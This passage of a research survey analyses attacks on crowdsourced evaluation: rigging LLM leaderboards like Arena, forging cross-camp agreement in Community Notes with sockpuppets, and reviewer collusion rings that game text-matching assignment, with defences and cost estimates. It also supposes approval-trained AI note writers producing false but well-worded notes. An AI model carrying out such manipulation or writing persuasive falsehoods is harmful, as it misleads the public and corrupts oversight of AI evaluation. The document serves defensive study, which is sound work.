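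The team proposes that the operator add random noise to each model's score before publishing the ranking and keep the true scores private. An attacker who copies the published ranking then copies the noise too. For each account, the operator can divide the probability of its votes under the published scores by their probability under the true scores. A high ratio suggests that the account is copying the ranking. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test catches more copiers at the same rate of false alarms.

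How quickly the evidence builds up depends on how much noise is in the published ratings. Suppose one model truly leads another by 100 points but the published lead is 50. Real voters would prefer the stronger model 64% of the time, and the copier 57%. After 100 votes on pairs like this, the evidence that an account is copying would on average be weaker than three to one, and reaching a hundred to one would take about 460 votes. A strict rate limit therefore weakens this test, because it spreads the attack over more accounts and leaves less evidence in each.

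More noise catches copiers sooner, but the team found that it also moved models by more places in the ranking on average. When neighbouring models are only a few points apart, even modest noise could put the wrong one first, and readers mostly want to know which model is first.

Adding noise to the published scores also conflicts with openness. Arena has published its ranking code and releases a fraction of its votes so that outsiders can audit the results. Anyone could use the same material to estimate the true scores, and the estimate would improve as Arena released more votes. The test catches only people who rely on the published scores, so it misses a hired voter who judges the other contests sincerely.

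### Changing which votes count, and how much

In the Google team's attack, the attacker abandons about 98% of comparisons without voting. Fleisig and colleagues propose that sites stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting, but they did not test this rule. It would block the simplest attack. In comparisons without the target, the attacker could cast ordinary-looking votes to hide the votes for the target, but this would take many more votes. An attacker who can recognise the other models could instead vote to weaken the target's rivals, which would help the target in every comparison. In earlier simulations, this was more efficient even without such a rule.

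The second choice leaves a pattern, however. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking for accounts whose votes always improve the same model's position, because genuine votes would sometimes lower it. They expect the check to work less well when an attacker spreads the votes across a group of people or rigs only some of the votes.

These defences don't help when an attacker chooses the questions and every vote is sincere. Here the researchers propose sorting questions into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. For example, if an archive has 100,000 contests in 40 languages and 100 of them are in Hungarian, an attacker who adds 10,000 Hungarian contests raises that language's share from 0.1% to 9%. With equal weights, its share is 2.5% before and after, so the added contests have little effect.

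Equal weighting gives forged votes in small groups more influence. In the same example, each Hungarian contest counts 25 times as much as its share of the archive would justify. An attacker with 300 forged votes would control three-quarters of a group that carries 2.5% of the ranking, whereas without equal weighting those votes would make up 0.3% of it. Very small groups would need a minimum size or a lower weight. The operator must also guess which grouping an attacker will use, since the attack works with types of question as well as languages.

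Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a formula that needs no fixed groups. It replaces the strength of the model in a contest with a sum over all recorded answers, counting each one more heavily the more it resembles the answer under judgement:

s(x) = Σ e^(score of the model that wrote z) × K(x, z)

Here x is the answer being judged, z runs over the recorded answers, and K measures how similar the two are, including the questions that prompted them. The chance that answer a beats answer b is s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Thousands of near-identical contests increase the sums on both sides, so each additional win should raise the target's score by less. The researchers report no test on real votes and warn that calculating all the similarities may take a lot of computation.

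Fleisig and colleagues simulated a defence against inserted models. In the Borda count, each place higher on a ballot earns a candidate one more point, even near the bottom, so adding candidates there can change the order at the top. A variant used in Nauru gives one point for first place, a half for second and a third for third. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found voters in Nauru tried the same tricks as voters in Kiribati, with far less effect.

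To carry this over to a leaderboard, the researchers ranked the models by how many others each one beat head to head, and gave the model in place r the weight 1/r. They then mixed this harmonic weight with the ordinary weight of 1, so that each of the model's wins counts

(1 − β) + β/r

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary ranking, and setting it to 1 gives a fully harmonic one. At 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. They repeated their attack with ten copied models at each setting and recorded the best gain for each of the 55 models in their archive.

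| β | Largest gain (places) | Average gain (places) | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The agreement column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. The researchers prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. The average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so this setting prevents extreme jumps but not small ones. Even with no attack, it also reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. A setting of 0.50 looks at least as good for an operator who cares about ordinary cases. The largest gain is then 10 places, but the average falls slightly and only about 19 pairs change order. Fully harmonic weighting is worse on average than no defence.

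These results come from one archive of about 100,000 votes. The researchers leave the effect on other attacks, such as forged votes or chosen questions, to future work. They also mention a simpler rule that would stop anyone from submitting many similar models at once. Arena has no such rule and lets companies test several variants of an unreleased model. Its listing policy slows the tactic, because a model on the public leaderboard must be generally available, collect at least 1,000 votes and stay accessible for at least 30 days.

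### What Arena and other sites have in force

| Defence | Evidence for its effect | Status on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Cost argument only | Required for some modes in 2026 |
| Rate limits | Cost estimate | In force, numbers unpublished |
| CAPTCHAs | Cost estimate | Under integration in January 2025 |
| Filter for repeated prompts | Cost estimate | In force |
| Test for abnormal voting | Simulated | A filter in force, method unpublished |
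| Noise in published scores | Simulated | Not announced |
| Harmonic weighting | Simulated | Not announced |
| Limit on prompting without voting | Proposed | Not announced |
| Equal weight for groups of questions | Proposed | Not announced |

When the Google team published their paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had rate limits, a check for malicious users and bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that screens web traffic. It was adding login and reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the CAPTCHA. For details the team referred readers to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which LMArena has since marked as out of date. The new policy covers how Arena lists and samples models without mentioning CAPTCHAs or bot checks, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether those protections still run or how strict they are. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the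 defences.

In September 2025 Arena added a filter that discards votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena said the aim was to remove arbitrary votes that don't reflect the quality of the answers. That description fits the random clicker in the Google team's simulation better than the attacker who copies the ranking, because each of the copier's votes looks sensible on its own. Arena hasn't published the method or the number of votes it removes.

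In a larger overhaul in January 2026, Arena began to apply its filters more consistently, including the one that drops votes when an answer reveals the model's identity, and extended the removal of duplicate votes to the image and video rankings. Arena reports that the rankings changed very little. This could mean that there were few bad votes, or that the filters miss most of them.

A March 2026 change to Arena's video ranking may have closed another gap. Members of a public Discord group could previously see other people's prompts and videos and vote on them, so an attacker could in principle have waited for the target model to appear without starting any contests. Now only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Arena attributes the change to its move from Discord to its own website and does not present it as a security measure.

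3D Arena, a smaller site hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face, has reported actual attempts at manipulation. It ranks models that generate three-dimensional objects. In the undated notice *Preventing cheating*, dylanebert explains that the site began to authenticate voters to stop cheating and bots. Some users still tried to skew the votes against certain models, and the site excluded some users from the count. The notice gives no numbers and does not mention AI.

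## Forged agreement in crowdsourced fact-checking

Community Notes is harder to rig by casting many votes than a leaderboard is, because its bridging algorithm gives little credit for extra approval from one camp. An attacker needs accounts that appear to come from opposing camps but approve the same note. Simulations suggest that a handful of well-prepared accounts can manipulate the core calculation this way. X runs further checks around that calculation, but it is less certain how well they would stop a real attack.

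### How a note earns its score

X, then called Twitter, first chose notes by majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, date the switch to a bridging algorithm to early March 2022. Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

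rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating across the platform, and i_u is the leniency of rater u, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful. The score of note n is i_n, which determines whether the note appears. The last term is the product of the rater's position f_u and the note's position f_n on a scale of viewpoints, and it is positive when both lean the same way. The algorithm infers these positions from which raters agree with each other, without being given their politics, but in practice the positions usually follow politics. Meta's system uses the same kind of calculation.

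The software chooses all these values together to minimise the gap between predicted and real ratings plus a penalty for large values. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 on scores and leniency but only 0.03 on viewpoint positions, so the software attributes approval mostly to shared viewpoint when shared viewpoint could explain it. To appear publicly, a note normally needs a score above 0.40 and a viewpoint position between −0.5 and 0.5.

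In an invented example, two notes have ten ratings each. *Gaming Consensus* assumes that the platform average and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, and this example does the same. Subtracting both from a "helpful" rating (1) leaves 0.66 for the note's score and viewpoint to explain, and subtracting them from a "not helpful" rating (0) leaves −0.34.

| Note | Positions of the raters | Ratings | Score |
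|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five at −0.5, five at +0.5 | Nine helpful, one not helpful | 0.49 |
| B | Ten at +0.5 | Ten helpful | 0.28 |

Note A clears the threshold and note B does not, although B has unanimous approval. A chart shows why, with raters' positions along the bottom, their ratings up the side, and a straight line fitted to the points. The score is the height of the line at the centre, which is the approval expected from someone who leans neither way. Note A has raters on both sides of the centre. Note B has only ten raters, all on one side, so the fit has to extrapolate to the centre, and the penalties favour a sloping line over a high one. In this simplified arithmetic, ten thousand more approvals from the same position would leave B at 0.28.

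X's version differs only in applying the same penalty to every note, however many ratings it has, which pulls the scores of notes with few ratings closer to zero. Ten ratings would probably not be enough to publish note A.

The same penalties create a weakness, because they keep new raters near the centre until they have rated enough notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that these raters look like neutral ones, whose ratings affect the score most. In the arithmetic above, ten approvals from raters at the centre would give a score of 0.57. However, X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.

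### Accounts with opposed histories

An attacker who wants to promote a note needs approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. *Gaming Consensus* describes an attack that forges this approval with sockpuppet accounts. The accounts first rate ordinary notes as people with different viewpoints would, so that the algorithm places some accounts on one side and some on the other. Then they all approve the target note, and the algorithm counts their votes as agreement between the two sides.

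The next table shows how much a single rating from the right position can affect note B. Each row adds one rating, using the same simplified arithmetic.

| Rating added to note B | New score |
|---|---|
| Helpful, from a rater at +0.5 | 0.28 |
| Helpful, from a rater at −0.4 | 0.46 |
| Not helpful, from a rater at −0.4 | 0.17 |
| Helpful, from a rater at +1 | 0.32 |
| Not helpful, from a rater at +1 | 0.50 |

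The last row follows from the formula, though it looks like a mistake. Before the new rating arrives, the fit attributes much of B's approval to its raters' shared viewpoint. If someone with a stronger version of that viewpoint rejects the note, the viewpoint no longer explains the approval, and the note's own score rises. This can happen when the existing raters cluster tightly on one side and the newcomer is further out on the same side. The researchers describe it as a theoretical possibility and arguably an undesirable property of the algorithm.

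To test whether attackers could reach the positions they need, the researchers simulated 100 accounts on X's public data from January 2025, which held about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Each account rated 100 notes and aimed for a position between −0.5 and 0.5. The accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

They then estimated how many extra ratings each note would need to pass 0.40, choosing the most effective rating at every step. They looked only at notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table gives the share of notes that could pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, and each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

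| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the cut-off for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes accounts at extreme positions that the simulated attackers did not reach. The 7.0% figure is based on the narrower range they did reach. By subtraction, accounts in that range could lift roughly one in seven notes in the second-lowest quarter and one in 200 in the lowest.

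Some notes scoring just under 0.40 are probably accurate but short of ratings, so the 27.2% in the bottom row measures how close notes are to the threshold and is a poor guide to how much misinformation an attacker could publish. Fewer than ten added ratings could not lift notes that raters had clearly rejected over the threshold.

The researchers also found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many published notes back below the threshold. One of X's rules makes this slightly harder, since in some cases a published note must fall below 0.39 before it disappears. Another may make it easier, because a note needs 0.50 instead of 0.40 when many raters attach complaints such as "sources not included or unreliable". An attacker who uses those labels may therefore need fewer accounts.

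### The price of one note

Like the leaderboard formula, the cost model in *Gaming Consensus* adds up tools, accounts and actions:

cost = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

Here c_m is the cost of the tool, a model that predicts from a note's text how the algorithm will score it. The number of ratings needed is n_v, the number of accounts needed to place one rating is n_a, and c_a and c_v are the prices of an account and a rating. The researchers estimate that the tool costs nothing, an account costs $3 for a month of a prepaid phone plan, and a rating costs 5 cents of someone's time. Ten ratings from ten accounts then cost $30.50, of which $30 is for the phone plans.

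That estimate is low because it leaves out the preparation. Having each of the ten accounts submit 100 ratings would add $50 at the same 5 cents per rating. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. If the attacker pays for the phone numbers throughout that time, the accounts cost $180 and the total becomes about $230. But the attacker can spread this cost by using the same accounts against other notes later. Either way, almost anyone with a motive could afford the attack, so the cost of accounts alone provides very little protection.

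The attack does not require generative AI. An attacker needs to predict each note's position and score because X publishes its rating data with a 48-hour delay, but someone who follows politics could probably guess which way a note leans by reading it. AI makes this preparation faster and cheaper. The prediction tool uses a language model to turn each note into a list of numbers, from which a small neural network estimates the note's position and score. Processing every note ever written would cost at most $20, and one provider's free allowance covers it.

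Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and its lead author was an intern on the same team. Their positions let them change the live system, and X adopted a defence before the paper was published. They also have an interest in showing that the system is now safe. This is less of a concern for the attack results, which are unflattering to X and rest on data and code that anyone can download.

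### Voting good notes down

*Gaming Consensus* starts from real ratings, which cannot show whether a note deserved to appear. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, researchers at Indiana University simulated the notes and raters instead. They gave each note a true helpfulness and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint, generated ratings from those values, and ran X's open-source code on the ratings so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

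When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. Real raters see a tiny fraction of notes, so the main simulations used 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, arranged to match the pattern on X. The average rater covered less than 1% of the notes. Even with every rater honest, the algorithm then failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes under the mildest conditions, more under others, and over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency.

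Honest raters also let weak notes through. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones fell short of the researchers' standard. Under mild conditions, though, most of the wrongly published notes fell just short of it, and the average published note was only about 1% less helpful than it should have been.

Hostile raters did far more damage. In one set of simulations, they worked alone, marking down any note they thought was good. The algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether when about 12% of raters did this all the time, or when more than 20% did it about 70% of the time.

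In the other set, the hostile raters targeted only notes that leaned one way, as a political faction might. The damage began when hostile raters made up around 5% of the total, and at about 20% the attack blocked every targeted note. At that level, X's code published about 1% of all notes on the targeted side, down from about 20%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one camp, the hostile share needed to suppress 90% of targeted helpful notes fell as low as 5%. In the most favourable case, it was 19%.

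X's code filters out raters whose ratings match a note's eventual status less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, the filter catches most hostile raters while they are rare, because their ratings clash with the outcome. It fails once hostile raters pass a critical share, because they start to determine the outcome and their ratings then match it. In the simulations with a targeted side, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

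These attackers mostly suppressed good notes. The share of unhelpful notes that got published hardly changed, so the study is evidence that hostile raters can suppress corrections, but not that they can get false ones published. The attack also involved no AI, since a simulated hostile rater only needs to recognise a good note and click "not helpful".

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people had rated at least one note by December 2025. On that base, 5% would be 65,000 accounts and 20% would be 260,000, far more than the ten accounts in *Gaming Consensus*. But the two studies describe different goals. Ten accounts might lift one note that is already close to the threshold, whereas the Indiana simulations concern blocking an entire side.

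An attacker might also need fewer accounts than the percentages imply, because some raters submit far more ratings than others. Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran X's code without some of these raters, a different set of notes appeared, and the result often depended on a few dozen raters. The Indiana simulations picked hostile raters at random, so most of them rated little. A group that rated far more than average could supply the same share of ratings with fewer accounts.

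Real people have carried out something like the suppression attack. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, reported in Columbia Journalism Review on a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, which had more than 160,000 subscribers. A note on one of its claims became public after about three hours. The channel then asked its followers to rate the note as not helpful, and about 24 hours later the note had lost its status. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other.

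The timing suggests that the campaign worked but does not prove it, since notes also lose their status through ordinary ratings. The subscribers were presumably real people. Those who rated the note down at the channel's request cast forged votes, while any who believed the claim and thought the note was wrong cast persuaded votes. Both would appear as "not helpful" in X's rating data.

### What X adds to the core calculation

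Besides the scoring formula and the filter for unreliable raters, X runs several checks that neither set of simulations included:

- It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings or recompute the score without them.
- It recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low must gather more ratings.
- It requires the minimum number of helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

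The check for similar rating patterns should be most useful against a group of sockpuppets, because the pattern becomes clearer each time the same accounts work together. To avoid detection, an attacker must use new accounts or cast many unrelated votes as cover, which makes a long campaign harder. The check should be weaker against ten accounts that act together only once. Requiring a minimum number of ratings from each side adds little protection, since an attacker who has built accounts with opposing rating histories can already supply both.

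New ratings are another obstacle for an attacker. Once a note is public, many more contributors see it and can vote it back down if it is poor. *Gaming Consensus* did not simulate this, so its count of ratings is the number needed to publish a note, not to keep it public. Publication alone may be enough for an attacker who only needs the note to be visible for a few hours, for example during a breaking story.

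#### Asking a random sample

As a result of the paper, X adopted a defence called population sample filtering. It distinguishes contributors who find a note themselves from those whom X asks to rate it, through notifications or a feed of notes that need ratings. For each promising note, the software recomputes the score from the solicited ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note does not appear.

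If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker with ten accounts would have about a 90% chance that none of them were asked. To get ten forged votes into the sample, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts on average, which raises the cost in the paper's model from $30.50 to about $3,000. The paper uses 1% as an illustration, not as X's actual sampling rate.

The advantage grows with the size of the community. To supply a tenth of the solicited ratings, an attacker must control roughly a tenth of all the accounts that X might ask, however small the sample is. The attack therefore depends again on the attacker's share of the community, the quantity that the Indiana team measured, and on X it would take tens of thousands of accounts.

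That calculation assumes that all accounts respond equally often. If only one in ten genuine contributors responds to a request while the attacker's accounts always do, an attacker with 1% of the accounts would supply about 9% of the solicited ratings. AI could help an attacker keep many accounts active and responsive, although nobody has tested this. The cost argument is the main evidence for the defence, since the paper reports no trial in which attackers tried to beat it.

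#### The cost in speed

Most ways X could make manipulation harder, such as raising the threshold, requiring more ratings or making raters solve puzzles, would also delay honest notes. Delay matters because a note doesn't help people who have already scrolled past the post. According to figures cited by the Indiana team, only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 ever became public, after an average delay of 26 hours.

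*Gaming Consensus* favours sampling, arguing that it does not slow the evaluation because contributors can go on rating any note they like. That seems right for a note that already has plenty of solicited ratings. For a new note, the software has nothing to compare until some of the people X asked have answered. Sampling 1% of a note's existing ratings would not help, because a note with 92 ratings, the average in the Indiana simulations, would yield about one. X has to solicit extra ratings, which takes up contributors' time. It must then either wait for them while a false post may be spreading fast, or let the note through with a weaker check, which would help an attacker.

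Goyal and colleagues propose a change that might avoid this trade-off. The present formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's score once it has allowed for their viewpoints. Their version multiplies the note's score by a number for each rater, ρ_u, which measures how well that person's past ratings follow the quality of notes:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

Someone who clicks at random gets a value near zero and hardly affects the score. The researchers tested the formula on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For heavily viewed notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard formula, so good notes could appear sooner. They also added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, and the scores of the targeted notes moved substantially less than under the standard formula.

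It would probably do less against the patient attacker in *Gaming Consensus*. That attacker's accounts start by rating notes as a believable person with a given viewpoint would, which includes preferring good notes to bad ones. By the time they attack, the formula could rate them as reliable judges. Goyal and colleagues claim built-in protection only against naive attacks.

X's defences are better suited to stopping bad notes than to protecting good ones. Recomputing a score without the most active raters, requiring approval from both sides and comparing against a solicited sample can each hold a note back, but none of them publishes a good note that hostile raters have voted down. The check for similar rating patterns can help with both problems because it can delete the hostile ratings, but it would struggle to detect thousands of real subscribers who each follow a Telegram appeal once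 or twice.

Outsiders know most of this only because X publishes its code and ratings. The Indiana team used X's algorithm because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its own. A comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also complains about the lack of access to contributor data. The files X publishes can also help attackers estimate their accounts' positions. But if Meta's version has the same weaknesses, outside researchers cannot measure them.

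### Notes written by AI

Generative AI entered Community Notes openly, as a writer of notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues that both people and large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) should write notes, but only people should decide which ones to show. People's ratings would also train a model to write notes that contributors with different viewpoints find helpful. The paper discusses the proposal's risks and sets out a research agenda, but does not test the finished system. Three of its authors work on Community Notes at X and later helped write *Gaming Consensus*.

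X opened Community Notes to developers in July 2025. Their software scans posts and submits notes, which then go through the same human ratings as any other. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) examined X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026 and found 24 active AI accounts, which had written 31,464 notes. He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style moderation rules.

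| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share of notes that became public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated helpful, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |

The AI share of new notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026, while people wrote about as many notes as before. Over the whole period, AI notes made up 7.4% of notes written and 13.9% of those published. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and most often objected that a note was unnecessary. X has since expanded the programme and also lets contributors ask an AI for a draft that others improve through ratings and suggestions.

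The higher success rate does not show that AI writes more accurate notes. X has limited AI writers to posts where users have asked for a note, and those posts may be easier to correct or attract more willing raters. The figures also measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. A model trained on approval learns to write notes that raters on both sides like, and these could include false but well-worded ones. If raters approved a false note, their ratings would be persuaded votes, and the bridging algorithm would accept their agreement because it was genuine.

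X's decision to keep people as the judges is a safeguard, but it depends on how much rating those people can do. In January 2025, 88% of all notes were waiting for enough ratings, and AI writers add to the queue. Multiplying Purnell's figures gives about 55 ratings for the average AI note and 81 for the average human one. *Gaming Consensus* found that notes with fewer ratings tend to be easier to manipulate, so AI notes may be slightly easier targets. Purnell sees the same figures as a benefit, since each published AI note takes a third as much of the raters' time. He suggests directing raters first to the writers with the best records. That would speed up good notes, but it would also give manipulators a reason to acquire a good record and misuse it.

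Control of the AI writers is also concentrated. By March 2026 at most 24 accounts were producing an eighth of all new notes, and X had not disclosed who operates them, which models they use or how X selects them. A malicious operator could write misleading notes in bulk but would still need raters to approve them. When *Gaming Consensus* appeared, no Community Notes product offered developers a public tool for submitting ratings, so anyone who wanted AI to rate notes too would have to use accounts that pass as human.

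## Models and simulations of colluding peer reviewers

A collusion ring needs far fewer people than an attack on a leaderboard or on Community Notes. Only three to six reviewers judge most conference papers, so the ring's main difficulty is getting a member assigned to the target paper. Models suggest that random assignment makes this very unlikely at a large conference, and that the methods conferences use to find expert reviewers make it much easier. Researchers in these studies invent a ring, give it a strategy and measure what happens, rather than observing a real one. Colluders don't need generative AI, although it can speed up one of their methods.

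### How a conference assigns its papers

*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) describes how large AI conferences automate reviewer assignment. Software gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score between 0 and 1 that estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. The score can combine text matching, the reviewer's bids, and the subject areas that authors and reviewers select.

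Many conferences use SPECTER for text matching. It is a freely downloadable language model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to papers that cite each other. The software compares the submission with the reviewer's own papers, by default the ten most recent, and takes the average match or, more often, the highest match as the score.

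A second program then chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity:

maximise Σ S_rp × M_rp

S_rp is the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, and M_rp is 1 if r reviews p and 0 if not. Every paper gets a fixed number of reviewers, and each reviewer has a maximum load. Conflict-of-interest rules forbid some pairs, such as close colleagues, but they cover only relationships the organisers know about.

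Besides bidding for each other's papers or adjusting their profiles, members of a ring can select matching subject areas, edit an abstract to suit a friendly reviewer's profile, or leave a relationship undeclared. Some cheats have invented reviewers, as with the 94 fake profiles that OpenReview found.

Organisers have worried mostly about bids. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) says that AAAI, a large AI conference, reported evidence in July 2026 that reviewers were coordinating bids outside the platform to review each other's papers. The computer vision conference CVPR and ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-technology conferences, have dropped bidding altogether. *ICLR 2026*, a post on the CSPaper forum, reports that reviewers that year could mark only the papers they were unwilling to review, and that some complained they would have to judge work outside their field.

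### Steering the text match

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether assigning reviewers by text matching is safe once reviewers can no longer bid on papers. They used 3,218 papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS 2023 and 7,900 of its reviewers. They picked pairs in which the reviewer ranked 101st in similarity to the paper. OpenReview sets the similarity score to zero for reviewers ranked below 100th, so these reviewers would almost never be assigned the paper without manipulation.

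In the simulation, the colluding reviewer could cut their publication profile to the single paper closest to the submission, and the colluding author could add a sentence of related background and some of the reviewer's vocabulary to the abstract.

| What the colluders changed | Reviewer reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Abstract only, software uses the average match | 32% |
| Abstract only, software uses the highest match | 49% |
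| Profile only | 41% |
| Profile and abstract | 93% |

Reviewers who initially ranked 1,001st in similarity to a paper reached the top five 67% of the time when the author and reviewer colluded. Using GPT-4 to edit the abstracts made it possible to test hundreds of pairs, but a patient author could make similar edits by hand, and a reviewer can trim their profile without AI. Attackers can also test their changes before submitting, because SPECTER is public and many conferences publish the previous year's reviewer list. Rankings against the 2022 reviewers were a good predictor of rankings against the 2023 reviewers.

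The experiment measured rankings but did not assign papers. It left out reviewer loads, conflict-of-interest rules and the other constraints on a real assignment, so the share of colluders who would get the paper is probably lower in practice. It also tested only one colluder per paper, so several honest reviewers could still disagree with the colluder.

To test whether those honest reviewers would notice altered abstracts, the team recruited 58 people with reviewing experience and gave each two papers to skim for ten minutes apiece. Each paper was randomly given either an altered abstract or one that a language model had only paraphrased. Participants did not know the study's purpose. They returned 116 short reviews, 67 on altered abstracts, and none mentioned malicious intent.

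That result is weaker than it sounds because the questionnaire never asked about manipulation, and people who found nothing wrong had no need to comment. Participants still called 24% of the altered abstracts inconsistent with the paper, against 6% of the paraphrased ones, a statistically significant difference. More of them also found the altered abstracts incoherent (26% against 15%), but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Their comments were most often about writing style, and some mentioned claims that made no sense or content missing from the paper. Hsieh and colleagues point out that carelessness or bad writing can cause such problems too, which would give a real colluder an excuse.

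Real colluders could also hide the changes better. In the experiment, nobody checked the machine's edits, and the body of the paper stayed the same, so a new theme could appear in the abstract and nowhere else.

Hsieh and colleagues warned the conference platform, which then built safeguards for organisers. One major AI conference has used them, and others have expressed interest, but the team reports no measurements from that use. Its recommendations include requiring reviewers to keep more papers in their profiles and scoring reviewers by their average or 75th-percentile match instead of their highest. In the simulations, the attack's success fell as the required minimum rose to two, five and ten papers. Such a minimum disadvantages honest reviewers who have changed fields and want to drop their old work.

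### Why the size of the pool matters

A growing conference has more papers to protect but also more reviewers to choose from. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, work out when that growth helps. Suppose a conference draws R reviewers at random for each paper from a pool of A people, one of whom is the author, and that the author has m allies in the pool. The exposure index is

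E = R × m / (A − 1)

which is the number of allies the paper can expect among its reviewers. In a pool of 10,000 with four reviewers per paper, a member of a 20-person ring has 19 allies. E is then 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.0076.

The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper cannot exceed E, because the expected number counts every such case at least once. For the lower bound, take the seats one at a time. If no ally has a seat yet, the next one goes to an outsider with probability at most 1 − m/(A − 1). Over R seats, the chance of drawing no ally is therefore at most (1 − m/(A − 1)) multiplied by itself R times. Since 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), that product is at most e^(−E). Together the bounds are

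1 − e^(−E) ≤ chance of an ally ≤ E

or between 0.757% and 0.760% in the example. If R and m stay the same, doubling the pool roughly halves the chance. A surge of AI-written submissions would therefore protect against rings, provided that it brought in more reviewers and the conference assigned them at random.

A paper that draws an ally as a reviewer may still not benefit, because one top score changes the decision only for papers near the cutoff, which are about 31% of papers in the model. Multiplying that share by the chance of drawing an ally gives about 0.24%. In the simulation, collusion got 0.243% of the ring's papers accepted, or about one in 410.

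Bidding changes the calculation. Suppose the software grants each ally's bid with probability π before it fills the other seats at random. The chance that it grants none of the m bids is (1 − π) multiplied by itself m times, so

chance of an ally ≥ 1 − (1 − π)^m

This formula does not include the pool size, A, so with 19 allies and a grant rate of 30%, the chance is above 99.8% whether the conference has 1,000 reviewers or 100,000. The simulated results for a pool of 10,000 were as follows.

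| Assignment | Papers won through collusion, ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

The 71.0% gain is close to the most a ring could achieve. The model accepts 27% of papers, so about that share of the ring's papers would have been accepted anyway, and the ring could gain at most about 73%. If 19 allies bid on a paper and the software grants 30% of bids, it would grant at least four of them about 87% of the time, enough to fill every reviewer seat with allies.

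In the calibrated model, each agent submits about 1.1 papers per review cycle, or about 21 for the whole ring. The ring would gain one extra paper roughly every 19 cycles under random assignment, but about 15 per cycle if 30% of bids were granted.

Neither case matches a real conference exactly. Even without bids, organisers look for expertise and don't draw from the whole pool. If the software shortlisted only 100 reviewers for a paper and all 19 allies were among them, a random draw of four would include at least one ally 58% of the time. A larger reviewer pool protects a paper only if it includes more reviewers in that paper's field. The text-matching attack can also weaken this protection by moving an ally from outside the shortlist to near the top.

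### How often bids succeed

The grant rates of 10% and 30% are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. Zhou and colleagues offer a rough check by simulating a conference with 100 invented papers and 140 reviewers. A language model played the reviewers, using the profiles of real researchers. They ran the simulation once with honest reviewers and again with some of them in rings of two or three, whose members bid as strongly as possible for each other's papers.

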